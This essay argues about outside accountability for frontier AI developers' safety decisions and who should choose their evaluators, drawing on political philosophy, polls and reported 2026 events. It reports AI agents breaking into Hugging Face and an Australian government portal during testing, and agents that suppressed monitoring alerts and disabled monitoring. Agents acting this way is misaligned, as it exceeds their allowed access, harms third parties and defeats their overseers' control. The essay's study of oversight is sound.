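# Whether AI developers should be accountable to outsiders for safety decisions, and who should choose the overseers

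## What outside accountability means and who reviews AI developers now

A frontier developer is a company that builds AI models at or near the highest level of capability available at the time. Examples include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. These companies constantly make safety decisions about how much risk to accept, such as whether to train a larger model, let their own staff use it, or release, restrict or withdraw it. In autumn 2026 they still made these decisions themselves. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reported that the Frontier Act, a bill to require testing under US federal law, had not passed Congress. The outsiders who examined models and safety practices mostly did so under contract with the company they were examining.

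On October 13, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that experts doubted the independence of these reviewers because Anthropic and OpenAI choose who carries out the reviews. The doubt concerns how reviewers are appointed more than whether they are honest. Even a competent and truthful evaluator has the job because the company under review offered it, and the company can offer the next one to someone else. The appointing body is whoever selects the overseers and can renew or remove them. When the company under review is the appointing body, the arrangement is self-selection.

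### What it takes to hold a developer to account

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the public-administration scholar Mark Bovens complained that people used "accountability" to praise anything open, fair or well run, which made the word useless for finding out whether a given official answered to anyone. He was writing about the European Union, but his narrower definition applies easily to AI developers. An actor is accountable when it has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a person or an institution, such as a minister, a journalist, a court or an audit office.

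Suppose a developer has trained a model that is unusually good at finding security flaws in software and decides to release it with a filter that blocks requests for help breaking into computer systems.

In the first stage, explaining, the developer has to tell a particular forum what it tested, what the tests found, and why it considered the remaining risk acceptable. Publishing a long document is not enough. Bovens treats transparency as only a precondition of accountability, since nobody in particular has to scrutinise what a company puts on its website. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has conceded something close to this about his company's reports, which run to hundreds of pages. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes his admission that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

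In the second stage, the forum questions the developer and judges its decision. It might ask whether anyone ran the model without its filter, how hard the testers tried to get round the filter, and whether anybody inside the company objected to the release. The forum needs answers and the freedom to conclude that the release was a mistake. Parts of this already happen. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, Anthropic gave it existing internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees.

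Accountability also requires that the actor can face consequences. If the forum finds that the developer should have held the model back, it must be possible for a withdrawal, a fine, a veto over the next release, or at least an embarrassing published finding to follow. Bovens preferred "consequences" to "sanctions" because he wanted to include ombudsmen, who often cannot punish anyone but still get people redress. The consequences need not come from the forum itself. For example, an audit office exposes waste, and parliament then puts pressure on the minister. Bovens insists that consequences be possible, because otherwise the actor is only supplying information. He also expects the possibility of consequences to influence actors beforehand. A developer that knows it will have to defend a release has a reason to test more carefully before releasing it.

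Company-commissioned reviews are a weak form of accountability under this definition, better at getting developers to explain themselves than at imposing consequences. Bovens accepts that an obligation can be self-imposed, and gives voluntary audits as an example. But he also requires that the actor feel obliged to come forward and not be free to give whatever account it likes. A developer that invites a reviewer in and could legally end the arrangement is a borderline case. The usual consequence of a bad review is publicity, which Bovens counts as a consequence, but its effect depends on the review being published and on customers, investors or legislators caring about it.

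The political scientist Lindberg calls the vocabulary of actors and forums a reinvention of the wheel, and complains that it blurs the line between accountability and every other limit on an actor's freedom. The complaint has some force for AI developers, because competitors, insurers and chip supplies also constrain them, and nobody would call that accountability. But Bovens does draw a line, classing orders, laws and financial incentives as forms of control that become accountability only where the actor has to explain itself to someone.

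### Having the right to judge, and having people accept it

A forum might do all of this without having the right to do it. The standard term here is legitimacy, which has two meanings that are easily confused. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) distinguishes them. An institution is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, and in the sociological sense if people widely believe that it does. A Carnegie Endowment survey from spring 2026, cited by Jefferson Public Radio, found that roughly three in four Californians wanted government to require testing of advanced models. This is evidence of what people believe, but it cannot settle whether a particular reviewer has any right to judge a developer, or whether a developer has the right to decide alone.

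Buchanan and Keohane had a specific difficulty in mind. Bodies such as the World Trade Organization make rules that bind people everywhere, and no world electorate exists to authorise them. Requiring full democracy would condemn them all, while settling for the consent of states would let tyrannies confer a legitimacy they do not have. Their answer is a set of criteria that an institution can satisfy to a greater or lesser degree:

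- Minimal moral acceptability: the institution does not persist in serious injustice, above all in violating the least controversial human rights.
- Comparative benefit: it provides goods that people could not otherwise get, and no feasible alternative would provide much more without excessive costs of transition.
- Institutional integrity: its conduct does not diverge grossly from its declared procedures and goals, and its procedures do not predictably defeat those goals.

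They add that democratic states should continue to consent, and that outsiders should be able to get the information they need to check whether these conditions are met and to contest the terms, including who holds the institution to account. They deliberately ask for less than perfect justice. An institution can be flawed and still legitimate, in which case the right response is to reform it.

The second and third criteria matter most for AI review. Company-chosen evaluators plainly provide a benefit over no evaluators at all. Whether they provide a benefit over evaluators appointed by somebody else depends on whether such an appointing body is feasible and would do the job better. Integrity depends on the factual question of whether letting a company choose its reviewers predictably yields ones who go easy on it. If it does, a review that the company advertises as independent defeats its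 own purpose.

Buchanan and Keohane also warn that more accountability is not always the cure. They point out that the World Bank has traditionally been highly accountable to its biggest donor countries, but much less so to the people its rules affect. An AI evaluator that answers mainly to the developer paying it would have the same defect. Buchanan and Keohane also borrow an example from the economics of used cars. If a seller won't let a buyer take the car to an independent mechanic, the buyer can reasonably infer that something is wrong with it. The case is harder to judge if the seller agrees to an inspection but insists on choosing the mechanic, which is roughly the situation when AI developers choose their own evaluators.

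Their criteria fit imperfectly here because they concern institutions that issue rules to states, and a nonprofit that tests models under contract issues no rules. Keohane later adapted the standards to places that lack both strong government and genuine democratic publics, so they can be adapted to other settings. They apply best to a body that would claim authority over every developer, and only loosely to a hired evaluator.

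### Evaluators, auditors, overseers and regulators

Press reports and company announcements use "evaluator," "auditor," "overseer" and "regulator" almost interchangeably, which hides how little power most of the current reviewers have. The four roles differ in what they can do when a company is deciding whether to release a model with a safety filter. An evaluator runs the model with the filter on and off and reports what the model could do. An auditor checks and reports whether the company's conduct met a standard, such as a rule that two outside teams must try to defeat the filter before release. An overseer can demand a change, such as a delay until the filter works better. A regulator can compel that change because the law backs its order.

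In this sense, hardly anyone was auditing frontier models in 2026. Krywko wrote in September, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that no standard yet existed for what a rigorous audit involves. A reviewer can compare a developer's conduct with its published commitments, which is a kind of audit, but the developer wrote that standard and can rewrite it. METR had long been careful about the word "audit". *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes its description of its early work with Anthropic, OpenAI and others as "informal pre-deployment evaluation procedures", and its wish for more formal arrangements.

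In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, says that outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour without other tools. She lists measurement standards, channels for telling the relevant outsiders about a failed check, a duty to repair deficiencies, and a clear division of responsibilities. Most of this is work for overseers and regulators. Without such a body behind it, even an evaluator with excellent access can publish its findings but cannot make a company act on them.

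### Where a company can lean on its reviewer

Independence is freedom from the reviewed company's influence, and that influence can enter at five points.

An AI developer can have a say in which individuals review it, as well as which organisation. In many cases, OpenAI also approves the individual members of the research teams, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

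Pay is the most familiar link between AI developers and their outside reviewers. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture to place evaluators inside the company, and that Anthropic itself has said pooled or government funding would be better. Payment can also come in kind. The companies that worked with METR in its early years gave it computing credits.

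Access covers people as well as documents, models and systems. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that giving an auditor a million documents has the same effect as giving them none, and that auditors mainly need to talk to staff. Access therefore also depends on whether staff feel able to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). One of the dismissed employees said people at the company were afraid to speak up, but OpenAI disputed this.

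The public may not see a finding even after an evaluator has made it. A contract that Reuters saw can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. To judge the risk, readers may need information that the developer considers a trade secret, and redacting it to protect the secret has the same effect as redacting it to hide bad news.

The fifth point is dismissal, which here includes not inviting the reviewer back. This power can influence evaluators even if the company never uses it. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, said to Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators tell her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." In Bovens's account, the actor (here, the company) behaves better because it anticipates the judgement of the forum (the evaluator). An evaluator that fears for its next contract anticipates the company's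 judgement instead.

### From the July break-in to the first agreements

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated. According to Mother Jones, they had two days on site at first and six in the end, and there was so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they trusted less than a human researcher's. Outsiders had mostly tested models until then, but these investigators were examining what had gone wrong inside a developer. On July 28, METR published an outline of the questions such investigations should answer and the access they might require.

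ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that further admissions followed over the summer, including the hacking of an Australian government website. The admissions helped make a small specialist trade a public concern, though they gave outsiders no new powers.

On September 12 Amodei published an essay calling for slower development and committed Anthropic to giving third-party evaluators permanent, employee-level access. In a post reproduced in The Tribune's *Must slow the pace down* (2026), he wrote that the evaluators would check whether the company follows its safety measures, report incidents, and assess models during training. Review would then cover the company's daily practice as well as its finished models. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised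 to do the same. Both pledges left the choice of evaluator to the company.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 29, brought in most of the largest US technology companies. It mentions an external "auditor or evaluator", but CNBC noted that funding, access and reporting were still undecided.

The first substantial agreement came on October 15, when Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access and that it wanted to be "publicly accountable" for its decisions. Reuters reported that six METR employees had office space, company hardware, and a right to publish that Anthropic could limit only by narrow redactions. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and Faculty, Accenture's AI business, had earlier-stage arrangements with less access.

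OpenAI followed on November 16 with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. A team of six from Apollo would spend four months inside the company studying whether models try to subvert the controls on them, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Goodfire looks more like a consultant than a forum, because its "primary audience", as quoted by ITPro, is OpenAI's own researchers. Outside safety researchers welcomed parts of the programme but said it fell short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen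 the arrangements. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought the four were well chosen, but because the announcement did not mention the September pledge, he took it as a sign that OpenAI was retreating from that pledge.

At about the same time, California sued OpenAI, with the state's attorney general alleging that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Whatever its merits, the suit put OpenAI's conduct before a forum that OpenAI had not picked. By early December, Amodei had turned to legislation. His second essay set out five elements he considered the minimum for an effective law, as Mowshowitz recounted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

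## Deciding whether developers owe outsiders an account of their safety decisions

In calling for legislation, Amodei took for granted that developers owe people outside the company an account of the risks they take. Plenty of people would dispute that. Managers already answer to owners, customers and courts, and nobody expects a carmaker to explain itself to the whole world. The argument that AI developers do owe such an account has four steps:

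1. Some safety decisions impose a risk of grave harm on people who have not consented to it.
2. Whoever imposes such a risk owes those people a justification that they can contest.
3. Nobody can contest a justification while the facts behind it are secret.
4. So someone with access to the facts has to examine the decision on behalf of the people at risk.

The claims about risk and justification are fairly sound if worded carefully, but the conclusion that an outsider must do the examining needs a stronger defense.

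### Imposing a risk on people who did not agree to it

The July break-in is a clear case of imposed risk. OpenAI chose to test what its agents could do in an environment it believed was sealed, and Hugging Face, which had not consented, was attacked. Another case involves Australians, who had even less to do with OpenAI's testing than Hugging Face did. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) reports that the state's complaint also cites an OpenAI agent that hacked into an Australian government health statistics portal in June.

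It is harder to show that the harm is grave. The known incidents were intrusions, and OpenAI says it has found none as severe as the Hugging Face incident. The case for grave harm therefore depends on forecasts, some of which come from the developers themselves. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) uses the companies' own warnings of serious harm, or even human extinction, as part of its argument for public control. A company that issues such warnings can't easily refuse to justify its safety decisions on the grounds that the risk is fanciful.

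Consent is a less useful test than it first appears. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Hansson (2004) points out that anyone who drives through a town slightly raises every resident's chance of being killed. If imposing such risks required the actual consent of everyone exposed, any resident could forbid others to drive through town or a neighbour to burn coal, and everyone would block everyone else. Some philosophers ask instead what people would agree to under fair conditions. Hansson replies that reasonable people follow different rules when they choose under uncertainty, so there is no single agreement they would all accept.

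A lack of consent therefore doesn't by itself show that a developer did wrong. But it still matters who imposes a risk on whom. Hansson describes a polluting factory whose total economic benefit to Sweden exceeds the total harm to health. Its neighbours bear all the harm but get only a small share of the benefit, which can't be seen from the totals alone. Elsewhere he proposes that everyone has a prima facie right not to be exposed to risk, and that others may override this right if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Traffic roughly passes this test, because most people at risk from cars also get to travel.

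Whether frontier AI passes Hansson's test is an open question. Austin quotes Sam Altman as saying that the world should "accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology". Altman may be right about the benefits, but to pass the test he would have to show that they reach the people who bear the risk, including people who have never used ChatGPT.

Hansson gives a further reason to treat extreme risks differently. A government can set seat-belt rules by aiming for the fewest expected deaths, because there are so many accidents that luck evens out and the policy does save lives. This reasoning does not work for nuclear war, because there are too few cases for luck to even out. A developer that accepts a small chance of catastrophe likewise cannot defend the decision by its average result over thousands of similar decisions.

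OpenAI has also compared AI with cars. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Altman and his chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, arguing that society made driving safer by improving roads and enforcing traffic laws, without stopping people from driving. This is a fair argument against banning AI development but a poor one against outside review, since carmakers do not enforce the traffic laws.

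### Why good decisions still need a justification

A developer that judges its risks well and makes the right decision may still owe outsiders an explanation. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, the philosopher Lazar (2022) argues that good results are not enough to justify some people's power over others. He defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they cannot do the same in return. To be justified, power must serve a good purpose, follow proper procedures, and be held by someone with the right to exercise it. Proper procedures include rules that people know in advance and ways for them to challenge decisions and ultimately replace the decision-makers. Lazar rejects the view that competence alone gives anyone the right to rule.

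Lazar applies the most demanding standards to power that governs, meaning power that settles, implements and enforces an institution's norms. Deciding which requests ChatGPT will refuse fits this description, but running a risky test in a laboratory doesn't obviously fit, since nobody at Hugging Face was following OpenAI's rules. Lazar's argument therefore better suits the restrictions a developer places on its users, while Hansson's applies to the people its tests might harm. The second step of the argument needs both to cover the full range of safety decisions.

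Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) gives another reason to demand an account from a developer that behaves well. Pettit holds that people are unfree if someone can interfere in their lives at will, even if that person never does, as with a slave whose master is kind. On this view, people who depend on a developer's good intentions have a complaint before anything goes wrong, and the remedy is to make the developer answer their objections. Pettit thinks that people can contest a decision only if they can examine the reasons for it, have a channel for objecting, and have a forum that will hear the objection properly.

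Lazar rejects Pettit's account of freedom because he thinks removing every possibility of interference is both impossible and undesirable. He would rather reduce the risk of wrongful interference. This seems the more practical aim for AI, since no reviewer could make it impossible for a developer that can build powerful models to misuse them. But both philosophers want people to have some control over those with power over them, and neither would accept a company's good record as a substitute.

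### What people need to know, and who can find it out

Lazar illustrates the problem with secrecy by imagining a town that appoints 100 special litter constables. A computer picks them at random and notifies them privately, and nobody keeps a record. When one of them orders a passer-by to pick up some litter, the passer-by cannot tell a real constable from an impostor, so the order gives them no reason to obey. Lazar concludes that authority depends partly on people being able to verify it. A developer's assurance that a model passed its safety tests has a similar weakness if no outsider can check it.

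By his fairly modest standard, a reasonably competent citizen should be able to tell whether someone is using power properly, without needing an explanation of every decision or access to every detail. A developer could meet much of this standard by explaining what results would stop a release, who can override that rule, and how often they have done so, while keeping the test questions secret.

But publishing more would only partly solve the problem. Lazar identifies two other obstacles, complexity and the fact that even researchers often cannot explain why a model behaves as it does. OpenAI released its GPT-4 model with a technical paper of about 100 pages and a 60-page document on risks. Both documents were informative, but they also showed how many layers of training and filtering could account for any one result. Few citizens could use them to decide whether the release was justified,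 so someone with more time and skill has to do it for them.

The argument is least secure here. An expert who studies everything but reports only to the company has not examined the decision on anyone else's behalf. On Lazar's account, the people who authorise the use of power must be able to find out whether its holders are using it properly, so the expert would at least have to publish a verdict with reasons that outsiders can follow. Outsiders would also need grounds for trusting the expert, and those grounds are weaker if the company chose the expert. The four steps support more than hiring a qualified evaluator. They support an examination that informs the people at risk and is accountable to them in some way.

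### To whom developers owe the account

The philosophers agree more about whether developers owe an account than about who should receive it. The Australian portal illustrates the difference between these questions, because the company was in California and the people at risk were abroad.

Robert Goodin gives the widest answer in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). He starts from the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. But who is affected depends on the decision, which isn't known when the participants are chosen. Goodin concludes that the principle covers everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which is nearly everyone in the world. He recognises that this is impractical, and considers alternatives such as limiting what a smaller group may decide or making it compensate outsiders. For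 AI, his principle would include Australians and anyone else whose computers an escaped agent could reach. Goodin was writing about votes, though, and billions of people could more easily be given an explanation than a vote.

Hansson's approach also covers everyone at risk, but gives each of them a separate complaint, so benefits to Californians would not cancel a risk to an Australian. Lazar thinks developers owe explanations primarily to the political community that authorises their power, and only secondarily to the individuals harmed. His view works well for an American company governing American users, but is harder to apply to the Australian case. American voters might authorise OpenAI to take risks at home, but it is hard to see how they could authorise it to do so with Australian health data.

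In Pettit's account, people contest decisions mainly through the institutions of a state, and the states best placed to control OpenAI are California and the United States. In practice, Australians would have to persuade their own government to take up the matter.

Elizabeth Anderson's *Private Government* (2017) suggests a much narrower audience for such an account. Anderson argues that employers govern their workers, since they give orders and punish disobedience, and that this government is "private" because the workers have no standing to question it. Her argument implies that developers owe an account first to their own staff. By that standard, OpenAI acted wrongly if it dismissed employees in October for speaking to evaluators. The argument might also extend to users who accept terms they had no part in writing, although leaving a chatbot is easier than leaving a job. It gives little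 reason to include the owner of a server that an escaped agent attacks, because the company does not govern that person.

The kind of oversight people should want depends partly on which outsiders developers owe an account. A consumer regulator can act for users, and a state attorney general can act for the state's residents. No existing body acts for everyone in the world who might be at risk, so a public report is probably the closest thing to an account they could get.

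### Whether owners, customers and courts already hold developers to account

The economist Milton Friedman would have doubted that developers owe outsiders an account of their safety decisions. In *The Social Responsibility of Business Is to Increase Its Profits* (1970), he argued that managers work for a company's owners and should make money for them within the law and ordinary ethical custom, without deception or fraud. He thought a manager who spends the owners' money on social causes is in effect taxing them without having been elected. It would follow that legislators should decide how much risk is legal, and that an outside reviewer with its own view of acceptable risk should not interfere.

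But Friedman's objection to unelected managers doing the work of government also applies to a chief executive who decides how much risk of catastrophe the public should bear. Austin makes a similar complaint, that nobody elected Altman to trade harms against benefits. Friedman also accepted that government may have to act when a transaction harms third parties. His argument is a reason for legislators to require outside review rather than leave it to managers' consciences, and it gives little support to having no review.

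Customers can also put pressure on developers by moving to a competitor, but this works best for faults they notice. The July attack harmed Hugging Face, and a ChatGPT subscriber might have noticed no difference in the service. Developers sometimes act cautiously without being ordered to. Keith (2026) mentions in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* that OpenAI delayed its newest model in September because of safety concerns. The delay was evidence of restraint, but outsiders had only the company's account of how it had weighed the risk.

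The law is a more serious alternative to outside review. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, argued against a coordinated slowdown partly because developers already face enormous liability if their models do damage, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. A year earlier, Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, said that all antitrust, consumer-protection and criminal laws applied to OpenAI, and that the state would leave it to the company to work out how to make ChatGPT safer, according to The San Francisco Standard's *California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety* (2025). An advantage of this approach is that the state can punish a company for causing harm without understanding how its model works.

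Bonta's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on November 16, 2026, is a good test of how far existing law can hold developers accountable. He relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law, which covers harm to a community or a considerable number of people. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that no court has yet ruled whether OpenAI broke either law, and that the 80 losses of control in the complaint are incidents the company reported, not 80 confirmed attacks.

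The suit does well by Bovens's definition of accountability. In the nuisance claim, Bonta argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value, and the second step of the argument requires OpenAI to defend almost exactly this kind of justification. OpenAI could also face consequences. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the conduct he considers illegal.

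An order to improve monitoring would probably matter more than the fines. The state seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the fines would total $400,000, which is little money for a leading AI company. The total could be much larger if the court counted violations differently, for example by counting misleading statements.

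Even the state has had difficulty getting an explanation from OpenAI. Bonta's office served a subpoena at the end of September. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that the state's complaint describes the response as "just a smattering of publicly available information", together with blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed the attorney general's office several times and published detailed technical and independent reports. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, told Myrow that discovery, in which each side in a lawsuit obtains evidence from the other, could produce a fuller account of what happened. Myrow added that this depends on the case not settling before trial.

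Some harms are also unlikely to lead to a successful lawsuit. Hansson imagines three chemicals, each of which gives cancer to five extra people in every thousand exposed. The first causes a disease that almost nobody else gets, so doctors can identify the victims. The second raises the rate of leukaemia from 1 to 1.5 per cent, which shows up in statistics although no individual patient can prove the cause. The third raises the rate of lung cancer from 10 to 10.5 per cent, which researchers cannot distinguish from chance. Only victims of the first have an obvious case. If a model made fraud or cyberattacks slightly more common, its victims could be in the same position as people exposed to the third chemical. Somebody would have to examine the risk before release, because there might be no provable injury afterwards.

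Public prosecutors have mixed motives as well. The Los Angeles Times reports that California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this investment helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta sued anyway, but a state with so much to lose might hesitate to seek a remedy that seriously slowed either company.

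Most of the other legal action concerns harm to users. In June, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and its attorney general alleged that the company had put speed and profit ahead of user safety. *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general* (Lyn, 2026) reported that 42 attorneys general demanded documents later that month on matters such as advertising, health data and the treatment of minors. Florida has since asked a court to stop OpenAI's work on frontier models unless third parties oversee it. If the court agreed, existing law would become a way to obtain outside review instead of an alternative to it.

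The inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, is a weaker test because it is at an earlier stage. The agency opened an investigation of AI companies in the summer and confirmed it on September 30, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. It then subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on security incidents, safeguards and marketing. A source cited in Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* claimed that the agency also plans to seek testimony from their top executives. The investigation could produce a thorough account, but the agency's authority concerns unfair or deceptive practices that affect consumers, it has not said whether it found any violation, and Myrow notes that such investigations can take years.

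The agency also favors moving fast on AI. Austin quotes one of its officials as saying "We need to win this SI race absolutely" (SI is superintelligence). The agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, sits on a White House task force whose job includes managing relations with the companies he is investigating. The companies did not choose the agency to investigate them, but it has its own reasons to avoid slowing them down.

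Existing law therefore does provide accountability, but it comes late. Austin goes too far in claiming that companies make these decisions without any political accountability, since an elected attorney general is suing one of them. But the California lawsuit came more than three months after the July attack, and courts are better at judging an incident than at examining a decision before it causes harm. In November, nonprofits including Public Citizen tried to change that by suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX to stop further development, arguing that the companies cannot adequately control their systems, according to Sostav's *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности*. If they won, courts would become a much stronger check on developers.

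Bonta does not seem to think existing law is enough. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) says that he and a bipartisan group of attorneys general had recently urged Congress to regulate large AI models and their developers.

### Expertise, secrets and the race

Developers know their own models better than almost anyone else, and an outsider who misunderstands a test may demand a useless precaution or miss a real danger. Even the investigators of the July attack had to rely on AI agents for much of their analysis. These difficulties are a good reason to choose reviewers carefully, but a weaker reason to leave the decision with the developer, because experts also make mistakes. Hansson observes that the chance that the experts are wrong may be the largest part of the risk for a layperson. An outside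 specialist can ask how the developer could be wrong without knowing more about the model than the people who built it.

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, written for the state's governor. They argued for "trust but verify", under which government draws on the industry's expertise but has others check companies' safety claims. They cited consumer products and energy as fields where this combination had proved useful. They also thought existing regulators might be able to handle some of the risks that incident reports uncover.

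Secrecy has legitimate uses too. A full report on how an agent escaped could help another agent escape, and a competitor could benefit from details of how a company trains its models. But a company can show information to a reviewer without publishing it. Courts regularly handle trade secrets without releasing them, and Lazar's standard requires only enough information for a competent citizen to judge whether the company is using its power properly. A reviewer could still leak something, and the risk grows with the number of people who have access. That favours a few reviewers with secure facilities over general disclosure, although most people will then have to trust somebody's summary.

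Delay is the harder problem. If one company waits for a reviewer while a rival doesn't, the careful company may lose its lead and the world may end up with the less careful company's model. President Trump has made the same argument about China. A developer that believes it is safer than its rivals could conclude that accepting review would make everyone less safe.

That conclusion depends on claims outsiders have good reason to question, such as how large the company's lead is and whether it really is more careful. The company is badly placed to judge either claim because it profits from a favorable answer. How much delay a review causes also depends on when it starts. Evaluators who work alongside a training run may add little, while a review that begins just before release could add weeks. Developers also already stop for safety reasons when they find problems themselves. Competition is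 still a reason to apply the same requirements to every frontier developer, and the argument keeps some weight when a serious competitor is outside the law's reach. But developers still owe an explanation of why they thought the race justified the risk.

### Accountability without mass participation

In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich criticises proposals to involve more of the public in more decisions about AI. He argues that most of these decisions do not need democratic authorisation, and that existing institutions already govern many of them. Participation also takes time and money, which can produce new injustices, and a process that relies on popular concern can overlook moral problems that people have not noticed. He doubts that more participation is the right response to the injustices that motivate the demand for it.

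Much of this is persuasive. A public vote on whether a model should have a particular filter would take a lot of effort, and few voters would have time to study the evidence. Himmelreich's point is strongest for the many ordinary uses of AI that resemble other business decisions, but frontier safety decisions may need special authorisation. Lazar would reply that when the stakes are high and a company's choices govern other people, the company needs more than a right to run its own business.

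Himmelreich would make administrative and executive institutions more democratic instead of increasing direct participation. He does not want to leave AI to the companies, and his proposal is compatible with a specialist body that examines developers and answers to an elected legislature. His argument is a reason to distinguish owing the public an account from asking the public to make the decision.

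### What the public wants, and why that does not settle the matter

Large majorities of Americans favour outside control of AI. The results below come from Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026), the survey company Verasight (2026), the Associated Press' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, and a Quinnipiac University poll covered in Elbalad News' *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*.

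| Poll | Date and sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | May 15–18, 2026; 1,002 registered voters | Should regulation put the public interest or innovation first? | 80% public interest, 19% innovation |
| Fox News | Same | Who should have a great deal of responsibility? | 54% the tech industry, 51% the federal government |
| Verasight | June 18–19, 2026; 1,690 adults | Should companies have to publish all internal safety test results? | 89% support |
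| Verasight | Same | Should the federal government be able to block the release of risky systems? | 81% support |
| Quinnipiac, in Elbalad News | Early October 2026; Americans | Should companies have to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development? | 86% support |
| AP-NORC, in Associated Press | October 2026; US adults | How fast is AI developing? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

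Support for safety rules is probably too consistent to be explained by the wording of one question. People are much less certain about who should be in charge. In Verasight's poll, 81 per cent of respondents would let the federal government block a risky release, but only 49 per cent said the government, rather than tech companies, should have the final say on safety standards. Only 30 per cent trusted the government more than leading developers to judge whether a model was safe. In the Fox News poll, slightly more voters assigned a great deal of responsibility to the industry than to the federal government. Quinnipiac found that 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, but 69 per cent thought it important to keep competing with China.

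On Buchanan and Keohane's distinction, even unanimous survey answers would not establish that a body has the right to review developers. In the same Verasight survey, 69 per cent of respondents supported making AI companies transfer half their stock to a public fund. If the 89 per cent figure proved that companies must publish their tests, the 69 per cent figure would prove that government may take half their shares. Most people would want to hear an argument about property and compensation before accepting that, and they should also want an argument about disclosure before accepting that companies must publish their tests.

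The respondents were also all American, so they cannot authorise anyone to put other countries at risk. And answering a poll is not the kind of authorisation Lazar has in mind, which people give through democratic institutions and can later withdraw. The polls do weaken one practical objection, because most American voters would support a legislature that required outside review, even if it slowed development.

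### Where the case is strongest and weakest

The four steps apply most clearly when a developer uses facts that only it has to make decisions that expose strangers to serious and irreversible harm. The best examples are decisions about testing and using powerful agents internally. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI disclosed early in October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn off monitoring. The company decides where such agents run and what they can reach, and the people whose systems they might attack have no contract with it and may not know that the agents exist. These people cannot take their business elsewhere, and the law will usually help them only after an attack.

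The case for outside review is also strong when a developer publishes a dangerous model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, because the developer cannot get them back if the decision turns out to be wrong. A release through the developer's own servers is easier to correct, but it still calls for outside review when the model could help users harm third parties.

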